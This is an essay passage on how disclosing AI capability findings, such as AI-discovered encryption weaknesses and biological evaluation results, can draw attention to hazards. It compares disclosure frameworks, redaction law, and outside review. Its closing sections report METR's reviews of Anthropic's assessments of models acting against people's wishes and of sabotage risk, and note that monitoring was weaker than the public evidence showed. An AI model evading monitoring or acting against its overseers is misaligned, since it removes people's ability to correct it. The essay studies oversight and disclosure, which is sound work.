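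Flyorov drew a similar inference from missing physics papers, but Valsorda published his within about a day, and anyone could read it. Valsorda may be wrong, because the NSA had not approved the methods it told operators to remove for government use, so its choices might reflect old rules as much as a new discovery. Still, the agencies should have expected expert readers to compare every recommendation with the previous ones. If guidance is precise enough for engineers to follow, other engineers can also draw inferences from it.

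The warning also caused harm without any attack. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to prove ownership, and its price fell sharply. Within hours, the owners of four wallets that had been inactive since bitcoin's first year moved their coins to newer types of address. This was a sensible precaution, but many early coins belong to people who have lost their keys or died, and nobody can move those coins.

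### A rival laboratory and a criminal learn different things

The December announcements could greatly help a foreign laboratory that has strong mathematicians and a good AI model and is deciding whether a search for weaknesses is worth its time. They could offer little help to a criminal who wants to know which target will pay this month.

In an invented example, a laboratory can spend a month searching one of five families of encryption for a weakness. It thinks there is a 10% chance that one of the five has a weakness it is able to find, but it has no idea which. If it picks the family with the weakness, the search has a 30% chance of finding it.

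| What the laboratory learns | Chance that the month's search succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.6% |
| One of the five has a weakness that a model can find | 6% |
| The weakness is in one of two named families | 15% |
| The weakness is in one named family | 30% |

The largest jump comes when people learn that there is something to find, before anyone has named a target. Bostrom's example of the atomic bomb is similar. The American agencies withheld the names of the affected systems, which protected the smaller part of the secret.

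But a laboratory that had been paying attention might have thought a weakness 50% likely after HAWK, rather than 10%. The announcement alone would then only have doubled the laboratory's chance, from 3% to 6%. OpenAI and Anthropic also found their weaknesses separately, and Google was working on similar problems, so it seems that anyone with a good enough model could have made the discovery. The announcement probably sped up some foreign research, perhaps by months, but a capable rival would have looked eventually.

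In every row, a criminal gang with no cryptographers and no frontier model has almost no chance of finding the weakness. The gang doesn't learn where to strike either, because RSA and elliptic curves are used everywhere. It would do better to exploit the fear, perhaps with fake messages urging bitcoin owners to move their coins to a "safe" wallet. Like the anthrax hoaxes of the 1990s, this would take little skill and depend entirely on publicity. If somebody later published a working attack, criminals could use it on a large scale, just as attackers tried the PHP flaws millions of times after that announcement. The companies reduce that risk much more by keeping their methods secret than they would by keeping quiet about the topic.

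By 6 December no one had publicly reported an attack using the weaknesses. We can learn almost nothing from this, because only four days had passed since the warning and an intelligence agency that broke an encryption method would try to hide it.

### Does a warning help people who upgrade slowly?

A warning makes rivals look sooner and defenders upgrade sooner, and its effect on any one system depends on which change is larger. Suppose a rival would have found a weakness in 24 months but, because of the announcement, finds it in 12. Without the announcement, a system due for replacement in 48 months would have been open to attack for 24 months. If the owner hears the warning and replaces the system within six months, it is never open to attack. If the owner replaces it in month 42, it is open for 30 months, six months longer than without the announcement. The exposure stays at 24 months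 if the owner upgrades 12 months early, matching the time the rival gained.

OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own upgrades forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. The American government had already moved its deadline from 2035 to 2030, and from 1 January 2027 its new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. Otto quotes a security executive who expects the most trouble at critical infrastructure and other organisations that lack money and staff. Some of their equipment cannot be updated. A public warning could leave these organisations worse off, and money and engineers would help them more than another urgent announcement.

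### The fear of theft, and the pause

VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work and use it to break encryption. Theft is a different danger from attention, because a thief gets the method itself and doesn't have to search for it. But attention makes the danger of theft somewhat worse, because two companies have now confirmed that they hold something worth stealing. That is a good reason for them to have tightened security around their most capable models, as they say they have.

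*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises The New York Times's account that the NSA had asked both companies to stop this research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The request came weeks before the rumours about RSA began. Governments do not usually ask private companies to stop mathematical research, so readers could infer from news of the request that the results were serious, even without the official warning.

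According to Geo News, the NSA is considering further measures, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, a first look for the agency at any significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do with AI models in this field. Reuters could not establish whether these measures would be binding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this case.

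The proposals do not clearly separate careful disclosure from slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to assess a discovery and respond, but opposes slowing the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard in her field. OpenAI and Anthropic cited it in their joint statement, even though Reuters's sources said that both had paused.

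The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters more bluntly, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A Reuters source complained that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

If the lag is really only 90 days, a pause cannot keep the secret until 2030, when the government is due to finish upgrading, and it stops American researchers from testing the replacements in the meantime. But nobody can steal work that hasn't been done, and a company a few months from a practical attack might reasonably wait until its own systems are safe. A short pause tied to a definite upgrade therefore has some merit. An open-ended pause mostly depends on foreign laboratories not looking, even though the NSA has just told them there is something to find.

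### Replacing encryption before anyone breaks it

The December warning was easier to justify because it concerned cryptography rather than biology. Defenders can replace a weak algorithm before an attack without knowing exactly what is wrong with it, for example by switching from RSA to a post-quantum method, so the companies could withhold nearly everything and still give useful advice. HAWK was even easier to deal with because its designers could withdraw it.

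Defenders can do less with a vague warning about biology than with one about encryption, because they can replace an encryption method but not the human immune system. A vaccine has to match a particular pathogen or family of pathogens, so its makers need some of the details that an attacker would want. Broad measures such as cleaner air only reduce the danger.

The timing was also lucky, because engineers were already replacing the old methods in response to quantum computers. Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, wrote in July that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of breaking codes. He made an exception for AI undermining all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. Anthropic's papers of 30 November are a small reason to keep that exception in mind. The company said they left it "somewhat less confident" in the long-term security of the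 mathematics behind two of the new standards, although Goldwasser notes that the attack would need astronomical quantum computing resources.

Replacing the encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it once they can. If an adversary recorded a diplomat's cable in 2024, the cable stays exposed even if the embassy upgrades its encryption in 2027. For such data, the warning only gives people a chance to prepare for the day it becomes readable.

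Cryptographers can also prove a danger exists without revealing the method, whereas the equivalent proof in biology would mean making the pathogen. A company that can break a cipher could solve a challenge set by outsiders and publish only the answer. If its attack were still too slow for a full-strength system, it could solve a smaller version. OpenAI and Anthropic offered no such proof in their statement, so the public has to rely on their word and on Whitehouse's assurance that the discovery is valid.

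## How do developers and evaluators decide what to name?

After they had made a discovery, OpenAI and Anthropic talked privately with the government and settled what to say about encryption. Developers test for dangerous biological ability far more routinely, so they can agree beforehand on what to report. The industry's most detailed attempt to do this is the Frontier Model Forum's short brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025).

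The Forum discusses attention hazards by name, warning that reports on safety tests raise awareness of how people might misuse AI and so "may unwittingly increase the very risks they seek to better understand". To limit this, it recommends tiered disclosure, in which information reaches a wider audience only when developers are highly confident that it will do no harm.

### What each audience learns

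Under the Forum's guidelines, the public learns what question the testers asked, roughly how they tried to answer it, who took part, which models they tested and what they found overall. If the test is a set of questions, the report should include one of them, without hazardous details such as the name of a virus.

Trusted networks of government agencies, researchers, vendors and rival developers get full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation of results, and the techniques testers used to get the model's best performance. Some facts, such as a specific way past a model's safeguards, should go only to people who need them to make a decision, usually the developer or a security agency. The Forum allows wider sharing of these facts once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a preset period such as 12 months.

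Keeping a way past a model's safeguards private protects secret information as well as avoiding attention. The worry about attention itself is clearest in the Forum's footnotes. A public report may name a sub-field of biology, such as virology, but the Forum says in one footnote that developers may wish to withhold even this, depending on the results. It says much the same in another about participants' backgrounds. The Forum doesn't explain why backgrounds would matter, but if a report said the testers had recruited specialists in one narrow technique, readers could guess which technique worried the testers.

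Withholding the word "virology" would protect very little, since anyone who thinks about pandemics already thinks about viruses. Withholding the name of an unexpected sub-field might protect more, but specialists in it would then not know that the test concerned their work, and could not point out that the questions were too easy or that the real obstacle was something else.

Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish the techniques that raise a model's score, because other researchers need them to reproduce the results. The Forum found too little agreement to recommend this, and suggests publishing something less revealing, such as the number of hours testers spent.

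### STREAM and the threat model

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (August 2025) proposed a more demanding standard for public reports on chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and produced 28 criteria that an outsider can use to grade a report. This first version mainly covers benchmarks, tests made up of fixed questions or tasks.

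They complain that companies often leave out basic facts. OpenAI, for instance, changed a published benchmark on laboratory procedures so that models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Such a change can improve a test, but outsiders cannot interpret the new score unless the company documents the change.

STREAM also requires a report to state who the attacker would be, what route they would take and which AI ability would help them. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, the attackers are a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. They are trying to make an agent from the top tier of the US government's list, and specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for them.

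| Detail | Frontier Model Forum | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks, and mostly private for the gravest threats | Public: type of attacker, route and AI ability |
| Sample question | Public if harmless | Public, with major parts blacked out if necessary |
| Meaning of the scores | Overall risk level public; detailed interpretation for trusted networks | Public, including which scores would count for or against a danger |
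| Techniques for raising scores | Trusted networks | Public |
| Details too dangerous to publish | Shared according to the tiers | An independent body sees them and makes a statement in the report |

The conflict over threat models is narrower than the table suggests. The Forum restricts "fully specified" threat models without defining the phrase, and the sample text names no pathogen or technique, so a Forum member could probably publish something like it. The two approaches differ on how much to disclose about the route. McCaslin and colleagues suggest saying whether a test concerns known or new pathogens, or viruses or bacteria. That is about as specific as "virology", which the Forum would let a developer withhold after an alarming result.

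McCaslin and colleagues would also let the developer leave out the detail, provided it gives that detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and prints a statement from that body in the report. They call this attestation. The main disagreement is therefore about whether a developer must involve an outside body before leaving something out. The Forum doesn't require it, but under STREAM, a report can't get full credit without it.

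An outside witness matters because companies have abused their control over safety evidence before. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Unlike Merck, an AI developer can plausibly say that publishing its test results would help terrorists. Sometimes this is true, but outsiders cannot tell when.

Most of the information STREAM requires would not help an attacker. Its 28 criteria include the number of questions, the grading method, the exact model version and how well human volunteers performed. Perhaps four of the criteria could reveal something sensitive: the threat model, the sample question, the techniques for raising scores and the safeguards active during the test. A developer that cites attention hazards as a reason for publishing a report with little detail should still be able to satisfy the other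 24.

In the sample text for the criterion on scores, for example, a developer registers in advance with an outside party that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. The figure is based on how science undergraduates performed on the same test. Mowshowitz wanted a number like this for Anthropic's decision about CB-2.

### When the rule depends on the result

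The Forum lists 18 categories of information and marks eight of them as results-dependent, so the right audience for them may change once the results are in. It reports that some experts want more openness when a developer says its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the ability is absent, the details are less hazardous, and outsiders need them to check the developer's claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall level of risk.

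Following both halves of this advice can reveal what a developer meant to withhold, because readers can compare reports, though each half is sensible on its own. Suppose a developer tests every model in the same five sub-fields of biology. The first three models do nothing alarming, so it publishes scores and sample questions for all five sub-fields. The fourth model crosses a threshold in one sub-field, so the developer publishes the usual details for the other four and says only that overall biological risk is high. Anyone with an earlier report can identify the missing sub-field. If the developer had never separated its results by sub-field, an attacker would have had a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly.

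The Forum's advice on naming models has a similar difficulty. It says testers should name a model that is already public, even though this may increase the hazard, because outside security experts can then help fix the problem. It also says testers should not name the tested model if the results show an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Both rules apply to a public model with such a weakness. Withholding the name would also give little protection, because there are only a few leading models and a reader could try each of them.

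A developer could remove most of these clues by publishing the same categories at the same level of detail for every model, whatever the tests found. But as with any redaction of harmless results, readers would lose details about models that did not need the protection.

That drawback is much smaller if the format treats each category separately. Scores, grading methods and human comparisons are safe to publish after almost any result, so the format could always include them. Sub-fields and task content can become hazardous to publish after a bad result, so they could always go to an independent body instead. Readers would lose some useful information about harmless models, but they could no longer infer anything about the result from a missing sub-field.

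Testers could also decide what to redact before they run a test. This would extend STREAM's preference for score ranges that evaluators set in advance, and it would stop a company from hiding results merely because they were embarrassing. It would work less well for unexpected findings, such as the exploitable weaknesses that the Forum warns safety research may uncover, because testers can't plan redactions for something they haven't thought of. To withhold such a finding, the developer would have to break its own rule, and readers would learn from the exception that something serious had happened.

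A fixed delay would handle surprises better. If a developer published all its sensitive details after 12 months, harmless or not, the wait would reveal nothing and outsiders could eventually check the developer's judgement. By then, though, the developer would probably have released several newer models. The delay would also need an exception for details that remain dangerous, such as a route to a new weapon, and that exception would reveal information in the same way.

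### Publishing the questions and hiding the answers

The questions and answers in a public test of dangerous knowledge together amount to a study guide. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed publishing the questions but disguising the answers with a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that nobody can feasibly turn back. The same text always produces the same string, and a tiny change to the text produces a completely different one. Well-run websites store passwords in this form.

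In Bricman's scheme, experts write questions on a dangerous subject and hash their own answers. An auditor sends each expert's questions to the others, who also answer them and hash their answers. The auditor discards any question on which the hashes differ and publishes the rest with their hashes. A developer can then hash its model's answers and count how many match. Neither the auditor nor anyone else who does not know an answer can read it in the file.

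They can still guess, so Bricman suggests a deliberately slow function that takes a consumer processor core about a minute per attempt. If a question had 10,000 plausible answers, one core would need about a week to try them all. If a language model ranked the candidates and the right answer were in its top 100, one core would find it in less than two hours. Bricman accepts this weakness, but argues that the scheme only has to make guessing less attractive than other ways of learning the same thing, and that a model able to rank the answer so highly arguably already contains part of that information.

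Bricman concedes that hashing doesn't solve the attention problem, because anyone can read the questions and see which topics experts consider dangerous. He cites al-Zawahiri's remark about the enemy's warnings as a reason to worry. He also expects a Streisand effect, because the hashes might attract capable people who enjoy cracking things but don't want to hurt anyone.

His remedy draws on password leaks, which often contain millions of passwords. Most belong to people of no interest to a thief, so thieves put much individual effort into only a few. A hashmark could likewise include many low-stakes questions as decoys. A beginner would struggle to tell them from the important ones, though an expert might not.

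The decoys make the score harder to interpret. In Bricman's example, 10% of the questions are high-stakes. A model that gets everything right clearly has dangerous knowledge, but a model that scores 90% could have missed every high-stakes question, and one that scores 10% could have gotten all of them right and every other question wrong. Bricman thinks these last two cases may be extremely unlikely.

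A model's mistakes are not random, because the dangerous questions are probably also the hardest. If mistakes were random, he would be right, since on a test of 100 questions, ten of them high-stakes, the chance that ten mistakes would fall on exactly those ten is about one in 17 trillion. But a model that had learned the textbooks and none of the specialist knowledge would score 90% and miss all ten, so this case is quite likely. The opposite case would require a model that knew the dangerous material and almost nothing else, which is hard to imagine in a general chatbot but less so in a narrow system trained on specialist data. An auditor could solve the problem by privately telling developers which questions count, as long as nobody leaked the list.

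Nathaniel Li and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark by choosing safer questions. They released it in 2024 with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and published the answers. They chose topics that lead up to dangerous knowledge, are close to it or are part of it. Experts then filtered out sensitive material, including anything subject to US export controls.

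WMDP therefore draws attention mainly to the knowledge surrounding a danger. Its headings show which research areas worried the experts, but only at roughly the level of "dual-use virology", and most of those areas were already well known. This also makes a high score only indirect evidence of danger, because a model can know the surrounding science without being able to help anyone make a weapon. GPT-4 answered about 82% of the biology questions correctly in 2024, so the test soon had little room to distinguish stronger models. A more revealing test would have to include the knowledge that Li and colleagues left out, and its developers would probably have to keep it private.

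### What the law requires of a redacted document

California's SB-53 allows a developer to redact parts of the safety documents it must publish. It may do so to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

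The European Union takes a different approach in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks and their reports on each model. They may cut material from the model reports only where national security law requires it. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the largest risks. A company may leave out of the summary anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, and the Code does not require it to mark each cut.

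Californians can therefore see that something is missing, and an investigator can later ask for it, but the law does not require the company to file the full text with the state. European officials have the full text from the start, but the public may not know what to ask for. The European approach creates less of an attention hazard because a summary with unmarked cuts doesn't show readers where information was removed, but it also leaves public scrutiny almost entirely to one office.

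California's requirement that companies give a reason for redactions can help attackers find the dangerous ones. Redacted trade secrets can make dangerous redactions harder to identify, but once a company labels some redactions "trade secret" and others "public safety", an attacker can ignore the first group. The law lets a company be vaguer where a precise label would itself be dangerous, but a vague label among precise ones would also attract notice. Giving one general reason for all redactions would avoid this, though it would make commercial secrecy look like public protection.

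Neither SB-53 nor the Code lets developers avoid mentioning the subject entirely. SB-53 defines catastrophic risk partly in terms of expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the Code lists the same four fields among the risks that signatories must assess. Developers can still choose which sub-fields, routes and tasks to name.

### What a reviewer with access can restore

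Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other dangers, the risk that its own models will act against people's wishes. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave the internal one to METR. Attention is a smaller concern for this danger than in biology because no human attacker is involved, but outside readers still have to judge the risk without some of the evidence, as they do in biology.

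In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's October assessment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report made them think its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

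The reviewers could correct the reader's impression without publishing the examples, as attestation is meant to do. The correction was only partial, because readers learned that the monitoring was weaker than it looked but could not judge how much weaker, or whether METR was being too harsh. The reviewers also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they would have missed anything the company left out of it.

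Access to unpublished material can also uncover mistakes. In May, METR (2026) used such material to review an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the report. It judged the report's own evidence inadequate. An attestation confirming only that the withheld details existed would have missed both problems. The independent body therefore has to be free to say that the developer's argument is poor.

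In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research inside the company. METR reports that Anthropic let it share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A redaction in an AI company's report may well protect a commercial secret rather than conceal a dangerous capability.

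METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the loss to outsiders more serious, because they are relying on METR's judgement as well as its honesty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside scientists would need some of the evidence Anthropic removed to settle that disagreement.

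Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra works on METR's investigations but was writing for herself. She thinks outsiders should only have to trust that evaluators are not lying, and should be able to form their own views on the difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also makes it easier to tell good evaluators from lenient ones. She accepts that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible.

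Cotra's argument is about losing control of AI, where the details would mostly help people who are trying to prevent it. It applies less well to a biological test whose details might help an attacker. But she also writes that developers find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information privately with competitors, and that they learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. If she is right, this is a problem for the Forum's plan, because a full threat model that it assigns to a trusted network may reach hardly anyone. Developers would avoid the attention hazard, but their competitors' safety teams would know no more than the public.

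It also matters who pays for an evaluator's access and who can withdraw it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where such close ties would often disqualify an auditor.

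METR's criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, and readers would probably never have heard of a vetoed review. Anthropic made no cuts to the October review, and METR changed only minor wording and some details in response to its comments. By November, METR had won the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the missing information mattered to its findings.

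METR has also adopted some practices that make its assessments easier to trust. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the full and the redacted drafts, so it could judge the redactions, and it found them justified on balance. In a later review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed the public and unpublished evidence separately, so readers can see how much they can check for themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states near the top that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

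A similar statement could accompany every biological report, whatever the result. It would assure readers, without naming a sub-field, that nothing important had been removed without a mark. Its value would depend on the witness being willing to refuse to sign, so a government institute with a legal right to the full text would be a better choice than a reviewer whose access depends on the company's goodwill.
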